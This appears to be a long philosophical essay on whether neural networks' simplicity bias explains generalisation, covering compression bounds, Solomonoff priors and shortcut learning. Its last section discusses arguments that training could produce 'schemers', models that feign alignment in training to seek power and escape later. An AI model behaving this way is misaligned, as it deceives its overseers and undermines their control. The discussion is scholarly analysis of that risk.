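For targets of 4, 5 and 6 and s = 0.1, w is 4.98. The model reproduces the three targets exactly but predicts 4.98, almost their average, for every new case. Weight decay with λ = s² would give the same w in a model without private weights, which could not fit the data perfectly. The perfect fit therefore makes the same predictions for new cases as a regularised one, and the private weights hold the leftover errors.

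If s is 10 instead, small private weights can fit the targets, and w falls to 0.15. The model still fits perfectly with the smallest possible weights, but it now predicts 0.15 for every new case. Whether the smallest fit predicts well depends on how the features are scaled. Real models don't have features this tidy, but in high-dimensional regression, many weak features that hardly overlap between examples can act much like the private features here.

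### Bounds from compressed networks

Proponents of the third premise do have a theorem to cite. It is the extreme case of structural risk minimisation, in which every hypothesis is a class of its own. If P(h) is the weight that the user gave hypothesis h before seeing the m examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

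The size of the class does not appear in this bound, so the class could contain every possible computer program. To reward short descriptions, the user can base the weights on file size. If C is the number of bits in the network's compressed file, a standard coding argument allows

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C × ln 2 + 2 ln C

where the last term covers the cost of marking where the file ends. Wilson describes the procedure: train a network by any method, measure its training error, measure the size of its stored file, and put both numbers into the formula.

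CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception's 1.65 million weights take up 53 million bits, which gives a penalty of about 19. That is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A network that compressed to 1,400 bits would have a penalty of only 0.10, however many weights it had before compression.

The bound also distinguishes the two runs that the class-based bounds could not. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all takes at least that many bits to describe on average, which makes the penalty greater than 1. In 2021, Zhang and his co-authors proposed that any good measure of generalisation must give different results for real and random labels. Wilson points out that this bound does, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not.

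Compressing a network to so few bits takes special methods. One is to train only within a small subspace of the possible weights. Another is to use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a distribution Q over good weight settings. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between Q and P, so digits of the weights that don't affect performance add nothing to the penalty. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this family in 2022 to show, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

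Researchers have since extended the bounds to language models, which meant allowing for a loss with no upper limit and for words that depend on the words around them. According to Wilson, the bounds are informative for models with billions of parameters and can become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can take fewer bits to store. He gives no error figure for these models to compare with the 16.6 per cent.

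Language models have so much training data that even moderate compression can give a useful bound. As a rough example, a billion weights at 4 bits each take 4 billion bits. If a trillion words of training text counted as independent examples, the bound's penalty for that size would be about 4 per cent of the range of the loss. But as Wilson acknowledges, many language models have too few parameters to fit all their training text, so their bounds do not directly explain why networks that fit their data perfectly can still generalize.

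The description-length bound is limited when labels are noisy. Suppose the labels are yes or no and a random 10 per cent of them are wrong. A network that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong, which takes at least 0.47 bits per example on average. The number of bits therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the penalty never falls below 0.40. With 20 per cent wrong, it never falls below 0.50, the error rate of random guessing. Tighter versions of the bound exist for perfect fits, but they also have a minimum that more examples can't remove. A reward model trained until it matched every human comparison would have the same problem, because people's judgements contain noise.

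Wilson applies the term "benign overfitting" to two situations. In the first, a network that could have fitted noise is trained on clean data, and a short description can explain its success. In the second, the network has fitted noisy labels and still predicts well. Wilson shows that a quantity closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound worsens as more labels are altered, as it should. However, the description-length bound cannot explain how well a network that has fitted noisy labels predicts. The simple-plus-spiky analysis can, though only for the linear and simplified models it covers.

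### The missing step

Sterkenburg and colleagues challenge the third premise in a preliminary version of a paper dated August 2026. They know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function with good prediction, and they argue that the familiar name hides this gap in the newer explanations.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theory also depends on a suitable bias, because a small class may contain no good rule. But the classical guarantee that training error indicates true risk holds for any small class the user supplies, so stating it doesn't require saying which rules are good. The new explanation requires assuming from the start that certain rules are better than others. The model with private weights supports their objection, since the smallest perfect fit predicted well at one scale and very badly at another. They also cite Ohad Shamir (2022), who found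 that benign overfitting on one learning problem rules it out on others.

Compression bounds are the strongest reply to this objection, because they apply to a single trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer in a footnote that these bounds depend on the prior P and are tight only when the rules that fit the data are compressible under P. The connection with generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They note that Lotfi and colleagues make this assumption when they refer to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. They also ask whether Wilson's theorem is anything more than classical regularisation with weights based on description length.

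This answer understates what the bound shows about a network that has already been trained. The bound is valid even if the prior suits the problem badly, though it will then be loose. If the compressed file is small and the training error is low, then the true risk is low with the stated confidence, provided that the examples are independent draws from one source. This doesn't require assuming beforehand that the data have a simple pattern. The classical guarantee works in much the same way. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* counts it as an advantage that a poor hypothesis class will probably show up as a high training error. If that is a justification, a small measured file should be one too.

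Even so, the bound does not establish the third premise, because it favours short rules only if the user gives them higher weights. It is also only an upper limit, so a rule with a long description may predict as well as a short one.

Wilson argues that the choice of programming language matters little, because translating between two languages takes at most a few kilobytes, while datasets can run to terabytes. But the penalty depends on the number of examples, not on the size of their files. On CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte alone would produce a penalty of 24 points. His argument works much better for the huge datasets used to train language models.

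A tight bound doesn't always indicate simplicity either. A developer could train a network on half of the data, give that network nearly all the prior probability, and compute the bound on the other half. The penalty would be tiny even if the network took billions of bits to store, because the procedure amounts to a held-out test. Wilson does not describe the prior behind the 16.6 per cent figure, so we can't tell from the figure alone how much of the network's success to attribute to simplicity.

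The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the third premise. A rule probably has a low true risk if it fits well and its length, in a code chosen in advance, is small relative to the number of examples. This gives a reason to trust a particular network on new cases from the same source once someone has compressed it. The theorem does not guarantee that a learner that prefers short rules will find one that fits. In the experiment with random labels, the same network and training method could not have found one because none existed. Whether one exists for a real task depends on the pattern in the labels.

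## Simplicity priors, and whether the patterns to be learned are simple

A preference for short rules helps only if some short rule fits the task. Bayesian statistics seems to avoid this condition, because it can favour a simple model over a flexible one without assuming that the world is simple.

### The cost of flexibility

Suppose a coin lands heads five times in 10 tosses, in some particular order. One model holds that the coin is fair, so it gives every sequence of 10 tosses a probability of 1/1024. Another lets the chance of heads, p, take any value from 0 to 1 and treats all values as equally likely beforehand. Its probability for the sequence is the average over all these values:

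∫ p⁵ (1 − p)⁵ dp = (5! × 5!) / 11! = 1/2772

The fair-coin model gave the observed sequence 2.7 times as much probability as the other model did. If the two models started out equally probable, Bayes's rule raises the probability of the fair-coin model from 50 to 73 per cent.

The flexible model does worse, even though it includes the fair coin as a special case, because it spreads some of its probability over lopsided results. It gives each possible number of heads, from 0 to 10, a probability of 1/11, while the fair-coin model gives five heads a probability of about 1/4. If there had been eight heads, the flexible model would have given the sequence a probability of 1/495, about twice what the fair-coin model gives it. The penalty for flexibility, often called the Bayesian Occam factor, grows with the amount of data and is about 25 for 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

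The size of the factor depends on the flexible model's prior over p. If p could only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the fair coin's advantage after five heads in 10 tosses would shrink from 2.7 to 1.07. The conclusion also depends on the prior probability of each model. If the chance of a fair coin was put at one in 10 before the tosses, a factor of 2.7 would raise it only to 23 per cent.

The factor also favours definite predictions, even when they aren't simple. A model on which p is exactly 0.37 gives the sequence a probability of 1/1453, so it also beats the flexible model. A model that predicted the exact sequence, toss by toss, would beat the fair coin by a factor of 1,024. But there are 1,024 such models, and if they equally split a prior probability the same as the fair coin's, each gets 1/1,024 of it, which exactly cancels the advantage. If the successful model had a larger share, it would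 come out ahead of the fair coin. Preferring the fair coin to an elaborate model that fits perfectly therefore requires a prior that already disfavours the elaborate model.

For a neural network, the average over p becomes an average over random weights. If the labels contain no noise, the probability that an architecture assigns to a set of labels is the share of random weight settings that reproduce them. An architecture that made all 2^128 rules on seven answers equally likely would assign any 64 labels a probability of 2^−64. The ReLU network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied assigns simple labellings a much higher probability than that, so it must assign many irregular ones a lower probability. A Bayesian comparison would therefore favour the ReLU network on simple data and the uniform architecture on sufficiently irregular data. The Occam factor is valid even if the world is not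 simple, but it favours a simplicity-biased network only when the labels are simple.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover every pattern that a computer could produce. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, which reads coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a string of bits x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

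M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the shortest-possible inputs p that make the output begin with x

"Shortest-possible" means that no bit can be dropped from the end of p. A 20-bit program adds 2^−20 to the sum, and a 25-bit program adds 2^−25. If only these two programs fitted the data, and the shorter one continued it with 0 and the longer one with 1, the odds on 0 would be 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent.

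*Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, describes the prior as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data. It presents this prior as key to treating the problem of induction formally.

The mathematical case for the prior is strong. M is equivalent to a weighted mixture of a very broad class of predictors, which includes every computable one. Let a predictor's loss on each bit be −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If predictor i has weight w(i) in the mixture, then on every sequence, however long,

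total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of predictor i + log2(1/w(i))

This follows because the mixture's probability for a sequence includes w(i) times the probability that predictor i gave it. The mixture's total log loss can therefore never exceed that of a predictor with weight 2^−20 by more than 20 bits. If some computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to that process's probabilities with probability 1.

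### What the universal prior assumes

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, disputes many writers' conclusion that Solomonoff's theory vindicates Occam's razor, developing a point he first made in 2016. The convergence result requires only that every candidate have some positive weight. If someone lists a million convoluted predictors before any simple one and gives the predictor at position i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the first simple predictor has a weight of about 2^-40. The mixture's total log loss can then exceed that predictor's by at most about 40 bits, however long the data sequence, so the mixture still converges.

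Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the two ways of building the prior produce the same set of priors. Every mixture with computable weights is also the output distribution of some universal computer fed with coin flips, and vice versa. Choosing the computer is therefore the same as choosing the weights, and either choice is an assumption about which patterns to expect. The invariance theorem bounds how much the priors of any two fixed computers can differ, but across all computers, the prior probability of a given string can vary by any factor.

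Proponents sometimes assume Occam's razor when choosing a prior. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* assigns high prior weight to simple hypotheses expressly to do justice to the razor, then defends the resulting prior by its theoretical properties. The convergence property cannot justify favoring simple hypotheses, because other weightings share it.

Solomonoff's predictor also cannot be computed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, so it never converges on the sequence. Any predictor that converges on all computable sequences, as Solomonoff's does, must therefore be uncomputable.

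*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders' answers to these two difficulties conflict. They answer the first by saying that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate, and the second by saying that computable approximations are available. But as Sterkenburg explains, two such approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so defenders cannot give both answers.

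Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff's method and neural networks, in that both exclude almost no function and strongly favour simple ones. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting but doubts that the comparison adds anything, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of computer. The resemblance therefore does not count in a network's favour. He concludes that one has to ask which kinds of data suit the network's own bias.

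He seems right about the convergence result, but the loss bound still has some practical value. A mixture learns from little data when it gives a high weight to the process that generated the data, so a prior based on a chosen code will learn real patterns quickly if they are short in that code. A defender of simplicity priors therefore needs evidence that real patterns are simple, or a reason to assume so without evidence.

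### Simplicity as a basic principle

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen takes the second course for the laws of physics. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022), he proposes that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. He compares Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a rival that replaces the electromagnetic field with an enormously complicated law listing the value the field would have had at every place and time. Both theories fit every observation. Chen argues that if we are justified in accepting Maxwell's, simplicity must be a guide to what the laws are. On his view, nothing deeper justifies this principle.

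Chen restricts the principle to laws to avoid a logical contradiction. Consider general relativity and a second theory that permits everything general relativity permits, plus a few arbitrary extra universes. The second theory is more complicated, but it cannot be less likely to be true, since it is true whenever general relativity is. Likewise, in the mango example, "the border is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the border is a straight line or a quadratic curve". Chen therefore claims only that general relativity is more likely than the second theory to be a law.

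Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, argue against simplicity as the only criterion for laws, using rival accounts of quantum mechanics as their example. Their argument does not refute Chen's version, which also considers informativeness and the naturalness of a law's concepts.

The harder problem is extending Chen's principle from laws of nature to learned rules. No law of nature connects a grid of pixels with the word "cat", and simple laws can produce intricate results. Chen also deliberately leaves "simple" vague, to be judged by weighing several aspects together. That may be enough to reject a law that lists field values one by one, but it does not help in choosing between a network with smaller weights and one with a shorter description. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Chen has recently applied his principle to benign interpolation.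 They regard the general claim that the world is simple as a strong metaphysical assumption that is hard to believe.

### Physics and data collection

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017) that physical processes tend to produce functions that a network can compute efficiently, because interactions are mostly local, symmetries are common, and the relevant formulas are often polynomials of low degree.

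Locality can greatly reduce how many numbers it takes to specify a probability distribution. There are 2^1024 possible images of 32 × 32 black or white pixels, so an arbitrary distribution over them takes about that many numbers to specify. If the logarithm of an image's probability is a sum of terms for single pixels and pairs of neighbouring pixels, about 3,000 numbers are enough. This helps explain how a network of manageable size can represent a useful function. It gives less reason to expect that a particular task, such as telling cats from dogs, has a simple solution, or that training will find one.

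Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers may also introduce simple patterns into datasets when they classify things, choose examples and put them into a standard form. They do not mean that anyone writes the patterns in by hand, since an image classifier receives only colour values. They accept that text from the internet goes through much less of this preparation.

To the extent that this explanation is correct, the simplicity is a property of the dataset and may not extend to the cases a model is used on. For instance, a dataset that omits blurred or ambiguous photographs makes two categories easier to separate than they will be in use. Developers also arrange the data that reward models learn from, as pairs of answers labeled with the preferred one, but this doesn't show whether the preferences behind the labels are simple.

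### The case of photographs

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) work out a version of the premise for images in detail. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, they argue that networks generalise well on images because images have particular statistical properties that suit the networks.

Their main evidence predates modern deep learning. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, at 256 × 256 pixels, and measured how much of the contrast came from coarse and fine detail. At spatial frequency k, the power was

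S(k) = A / k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19

Doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 × 32, which amounts to zooming out, did not change the shape of the contrast distribution. When Ruderman later turned every pixel fully black or fully white, η rose only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Ruderman explained this with a model in which someone drops cardboard shapes at random on the ground, each painted a single shade of grey, so that some partly cover others. Let D(x) be the average squared difference in log brightness between two points a distance x apart. Then

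D(x) = P_same(x) × D_same(x) + (1 − P_same(x)) × D_diff(x)

where P_same is the chance that both points lie on the same object. Differences are small within an object and large between objects. If the apparent sizes of objects follow a suitable power law, so does P_same, and the picture has the same statistics at every scale.

Batterman and Woodward infer that a preference for functions with a small norm works on images because brightness mostly changes slowly, with sudden jumps at the edges of objects. They add that most training images clearly belong to one category. They expect current networks to do badly on data without such structure.

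However, this inference has a gap, because Ruderman's results concern how brightness varies within a picture, while a classifier assigns labels to whole pictures. Smoothness within pictures does not guarantee that similar pictures have the same label. Batterman and Woodward accept that statistics of pairs of pixels are enough to separate one object from another but not to tell a cat from a dog. They attribute that ability to correlations among larger groups of pixels, which they argue networks also learn. In the random-label experiment of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, the photographs kept all their statistical structure, but the network learned nothing that carried over to new ones, which confirms that the inputs are only part of the explanation.

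### Evidence across tasks

The coding argument about random weights also applies to tasks. Any labelling that a simple process often produces must have a short description. But the argument again doesn't show whether the process produces some labellings more often than others.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues showed that labels in real datasets compress well, and also tested whether networks share a preference for simple patterns across domains. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, could compress the labels of datasets from unrelated domains, including tabular data. Language models gave higher probability to low-complexity number sequences, and even untrained models tended to generate simple sequences.

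But a task can be far simpler than a random labelling and still be more complex than the functions a given network prefers.

Teney and colleagues found such tasks in their 2025 study of learned activation functions, which covered more than 20 datasets. They measured each trained network's complexity by its total variation along paths between data points, and compared this with its accuracy. When networks classified handwritten digits, accuracy did not depend on complexity, and the plotted networks all scored roughly 94 to 97 per cent. When networks had to output the digit's value as a number, accuracy ranged from about 45 to 75 per cent, and the more complex networks did better.

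Both versions used the same images and digits. Only the form of the answer differed, yet this changed which strength of simplicity bias worked best. Whether a target is "simple" for a network therefore depends partly on how the task is posed.

Tabular data posed a different difficulty. A small change in the input, such as from Sunday to Monday, can completely change the right answer, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap with decision trees on the 16 tabular datasets, but so did tanh networks with one tuned multiplier. This favours Teney and colleagues' explanation over the possibility that the learned functions succeeded because of their many adjustable points. The best level of complexity varied among these datasets. On a collection of house-number photographs, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy,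 so accuracy depends on more than the strength of the simplicity bias.

The best bias can also vary within a single kind of data. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their smoothed versions of CLIP for image classification, along with a transformer version. In the transformer, they rescaled the layer normalisation, which raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 2.64 to 3.31. Networks with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from changed conditions, such as wildlife photographs from the iWildCam collection. They were also better at resisting adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, if the attacker had designed the images against a different network. When the attacker had designed them against the network being tested, networks with a weaker simplicity bias resisted better.

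The transformer started with the stronger simplicity bias and generally needed less strengthening, and on some tasks it did best when made more complex. Smoothing and rescaling may change more than simplicity, so these results are correlations. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the same degree of simplicity is best for all image tasks.

### Arguing from success

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to treating neural networks' success on many tasks as evidence that the patterns behind those tasks are simple. They argue that this reverses the explanation, since simplicity was supposed to explain the success.

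The inference is not circular in itself. Suppose a network trained on 64 of the 128 seven-answer labels predicts the other 64 perfectly. This would have a probability of 2^−64 if the labels were arbitrary, but would be quite likely if the true rule were one the network favours. The success is therefore excellent evidence that the rule and the network match, even though the match is also what explains the success.

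The success supports only the claim that this network's bias matches the patterns to be learned. Calling that match "simplicity" is a further claim that requires a measure of simplicity and a comparison with other possible explanations. If the success is the only evidence for the match, then using the match to explain the success gives no additional reason to expect further success.

The choice of tasks weakens the inference further. Teney and colleagues' search found little to improve on popular image tasks, and they suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU-like units by trial and error on those tasks. If so, networks succeed on them partly because people selected the networks to suit them, and that success is a poor guide to how networks will do on other tasks.

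Independent evidence can avoid these problems. Ruderman and Bialek measured the structure of photographs without using a neural network, so their results can help explain a network's success without presupposing it. Experiments that weaken the simplicity bias can also test the premise, which implies that accuracy should fall on tasks with simple targets and may rise on others. The networks studied by Mingard and colleagues and by Teney and colleagues behaved this way.

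Extending the premise to a new task requires a reason to think that the task has the same structure. There is some reason to think so for photographs, because researchers have found the same kind of scaling in collections from quite different environments. For another kind of data, someone would have to look for the relevant structure in that data, because success on photographs isn't enough evidence that it is there.

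## When the simplest rule that fits is not the intended one

A simple pattern that predicts a dataset's labels well may not be the one people want a network to learn. Suppose a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training photographs. The rule "water bird if the background is water" is right 95 per cent of the time in training, and it may be much easier to learn than the shapes of beaks and feet. The background is a shortcut, an easily learned cue that predicts the label in training but is not what the label describes.

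Testing the network on held-out photographs from the same source does not reveal the problem. Let D be that source, and let D′ be a park where half the birds of each kind stand in front of water. Then

L_D = 0.05

L_D′ = 0.50

The training error is also about 5 per cent, so the generalisation gap is close to zero. But the gap is the difference between two error rates for D, so it gives no information about D′. Capacity bounds, compression bounds and ordinary test sets have the same limitation, because they all concern L_D. A rule based on the bird's shape could have 5 per cent error on both D and D′.

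### Networks that ignore the better cue

When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues published *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), all the earlier work they knew of treated the bias as an advantage. To study its drawbacks, they built datasets with cues of known simplicity. They measured a cue's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows.

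In one dataset, each example had 50 cues, and each cue predicted the label perfectly on its own. One cue needed a single threshold to separate the two classes. Each of the other 49 needed four, because the classes alternated across five bands of values. To find out which cues trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the one-threshold cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 banded cues at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. But when the researchers removed the one-threshold cue before training, the same kinds of network learned the banded cues and classified every example correctly.

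The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone.

In a further experiment, the simple cue could predict only 95 per cent of labels, while each complex cue could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the simple cue and were right about 95 per cent of the time. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The bias therefore increased error even on new data from the training distribution. Averaging several networks and training on adversarial examples also failed to make the networks use the complex cues.

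Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the misleading cues in real data are also simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's. The experiment with a bright pixel in images of digits showed that the choice of optimiser also affects which cue a network uses.

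### When a network gives up a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when a network will abandon a simple cue for a more complex one. It treats learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first send a rule and then whatever extra information the rule's predictions leave out. Leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the expected cost in bits is

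total cost = L(rule) + N × excess(rule)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The excess is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best predictions that anyone could make from the inputs. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total cost.

As an invented example, suppose that a colour rule takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.5 bits per example. A shape rule takes 2,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. The two totals are equal when

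N = (2,000 − 200) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 4,000

The colour rule has the lower total below 4,000 examples, and the shape rule does above that. If colour were a better predictor, with an excess of 0.25, the switch would happen at 9,000 examples. If colour predicted the labels as well as shape does, the switch would never happen, because both totals would grow at the same rate.

A third rule uses intricate marks found only in the places where people collected the data. It takes 20,000 bits and has no excess, but it fails on data from anywhere else.

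| Training examples | Colour rule (bits) | Shape rule (bits) | Rule using local marks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,050 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 52,000 | 20,000 |

Simplicity favours the shape rule when there are between 4,000 and 360,000 examples, and this keeps the network from learning a complex but fragile rule. With less data, simplicity favours a simple rule that is also fragile.

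Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a collection of tinted handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was 5 or more. Each image belonged to one of two environments: in one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed. A column of pixels at the right-hand edge could also carry a watermark, drawn from a separate set of random patterns for each environment. A network could use the watermark to tell which colour went with high digits, but only if it had memorised the patterns.

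One experiment had no watermark, and three-quarters of the images came from the same environment. Colour alone gave the right label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape always did. The theory predicted that networks would use colour when they were trained on few examples and shape when they were trained on many.

In another experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark. Each environment had 50 watermark patterns. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels and chose each digit's colour to match the flipped label. Shape could then predict the label correctly at most 85 per cent of the time, whereas colour and watermark together could always predict it. The theory predicted that networks would rely on shape when trained on an intermediate amount of data and on the watermark when trained on a large amount.

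To calculate the switching points, Marty and colleagues first estimated L, the number of bits each rule takes. For each rule, they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled everything except the relevant cue, then applied prequential coding, counting only the loss above its final level. They also allowed for half-learned versions of each rule, which take fewer bits but predict less well. They then trained new networks with all the cues intact, on training sets of many sizes, and recorded the size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

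Across all the settings tested, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The switch to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable. The switch to the watermark came earlier when shape was less reliable and later when there were more watermark patterns.

More data therefore made the networks more robust in one experiment and less robust in the other. Marty and colleagues infer that limiting the training data can act as regularisation. Developers would find this hard to apply, because they would need to know beforehand which cues the data contain and roughly how hard each one is to learn.

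The theory also helps to interpret the earlier results of Shah and colleagues. When the simple and complex cues both predict every label, neither has any excess, so no amount of similar data should make a network switch from the simple cue to the complex one. If the simple cue is right only 95 per cent of the time, a large enough training set should cause the switch.

Marty and colleagues note that their theory assumes each rule uses separate cues, so it predicts that networks switch rules suddenly, while real networks switch gradually and can combine cues. The researchers also note that real tasks have many interacting cues that each predict part of the label, and that they used only small fully connected networks and simple images because estimating L requires training a network many times.

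Prequential code length also depends on the learner, which limits what the experiments show. They show that how easily a network learns each cue alone predicts which one it will use when several are available, but not that the rule it uses has a shorter description in any other language. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because a pretrained network has already learned part of what those rules need, but they did not test this.

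### Simplicity and unintended goals

If two rules fit the training data equally well no matter how much data is added, only the learner's bias can decide between them. Some AI safety researchers worry that training data could fail in this way to distinguish between possible goals of advanced AI systems. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility that training produces a "schemer", a model that understands it is in training and obtains high reward so that it can later gain power to pursue some longer-term goal. During training, it could behave just like a model that cares about the task itself. Carlsmith assumes that the model has goals and plans how to achieve them.

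The argument that simplicity favours schemers, which Carlsmith discusses mainly in connection with Evan Hubinger's work, has four premises:

1. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, whether the goal concerns paperclips or happiness.
2. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a goal closely tied to what training rewards.
3. Among models that get high reward, training favours the simpler ones.
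4. Some of the many goals that suit a schemer are simpler than any goal that suits a non-schemer.

The conclusion is that, other things being equal, training will tend to produce a schemer.

Premise 1 requires scheming to be worthwhile for the model, and Carlsmith is unsure that it would be. Once a model behaves well to gain power later, its reward no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. Training could then change that goal without lowering its reward, in which case scheming would not have protected the goal.

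Premise 3 depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program that reproduces what the network computes. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, because a model that needs fewer parameters for its goal can use the rest to obtain more reward.

Carlsmith accepts premise 4 but doubts that the difference is large. If 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty take up 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model, each takes up a millionth of the model. More importantly, a schemer also has to understand what its trainers want, or it could not earn high reward. Both kinds of model therefore already contain the concept, and they differ only in which concept guides their actions. The extra complexity of a non-schemer's goal is what it takes to point to one part of the model's knowledge rather than another.

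Whether such a small saving matters depends on how simplicity affects training. Suppose a simpler goal saves 13 bits, about what it takes to pick out one of 10,000 concepts. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters, 13 bits in a model of this size should make almost no difference to reward. But if training favoured models in proportion to 2^(−length), as some results on small networks suggest, 13 bits would make the simpler model about 8,000 times more likely. Carlsmith's calculation addresses the first possibility much better than the second. He also thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer must do probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

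A related argument is that training will probably select a schemer because far more goals suit schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not accept it as it stands. If you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, the fact that his area has ten times as many Chinese restaurants doesn't make it ten times as likely that he went to one. A large difference in numbers can also be easy to overcome. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like one, and each training step could halve the candidates, 100 steps would cancel the difference. Carlsmith finds a weaker, "hazy" version more persuasive. In this version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why it won't happen.

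### The reply from generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take the example of a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

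19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet trained networks generalise to new ones. Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new cases. The weights of these networks were close to those of networks that generalise, but ordinary training still found the networks that generalise.

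Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments go wrong by treating every possibility as equally likely. They hold that attributing a goal to a network only summarises its behaviour, so counting goals is no better than counting functions. A defender who sees a model's goal as a separate component that explains its behaviour might answer that equal weighting is reasonable for goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

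The addition example is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, for the same reason that the even split among 2^64 rules fails to describe trained networks. It is less effective against the argument from simplicity. Belrose and Pope also parody that argument. In their parody, training should prefer overfitting, because a network that overfits can give a constant answer outside the training set, which is simpler than generalising. The parody fails because such a network would still have to store the training answers. Listing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition takes far fewer, so the network that generalises is simpler by description length.

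They also argue that if "simple" just means "likely to result from training", nobody can use intuitions about simplicity to work out which goals are likely. This seems right. They add that networks tend to prefer functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. This is weaker evidence, since a language model's answer can already depend on a single word such as "not".

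In the comments on the essay, defenders of the counting argument said that one should weight goals by their simplicity before counting them. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity then amount to the same thing. If one kind of model takes 20 bits fewer to specify than another, then in a memory of fixed size it leaves those 20 bits free to take any value, so there are 2^20 ways of building the simpler model for each way of building the other. This is close to Valle Pérez and colleagues' explanation of why random network parameters favour simple functions. A critic asked what counting adds once the goals are weighted. It seems to add very little, so the dispute is about how to weight goals, and the participants cite no measurements of those weights.

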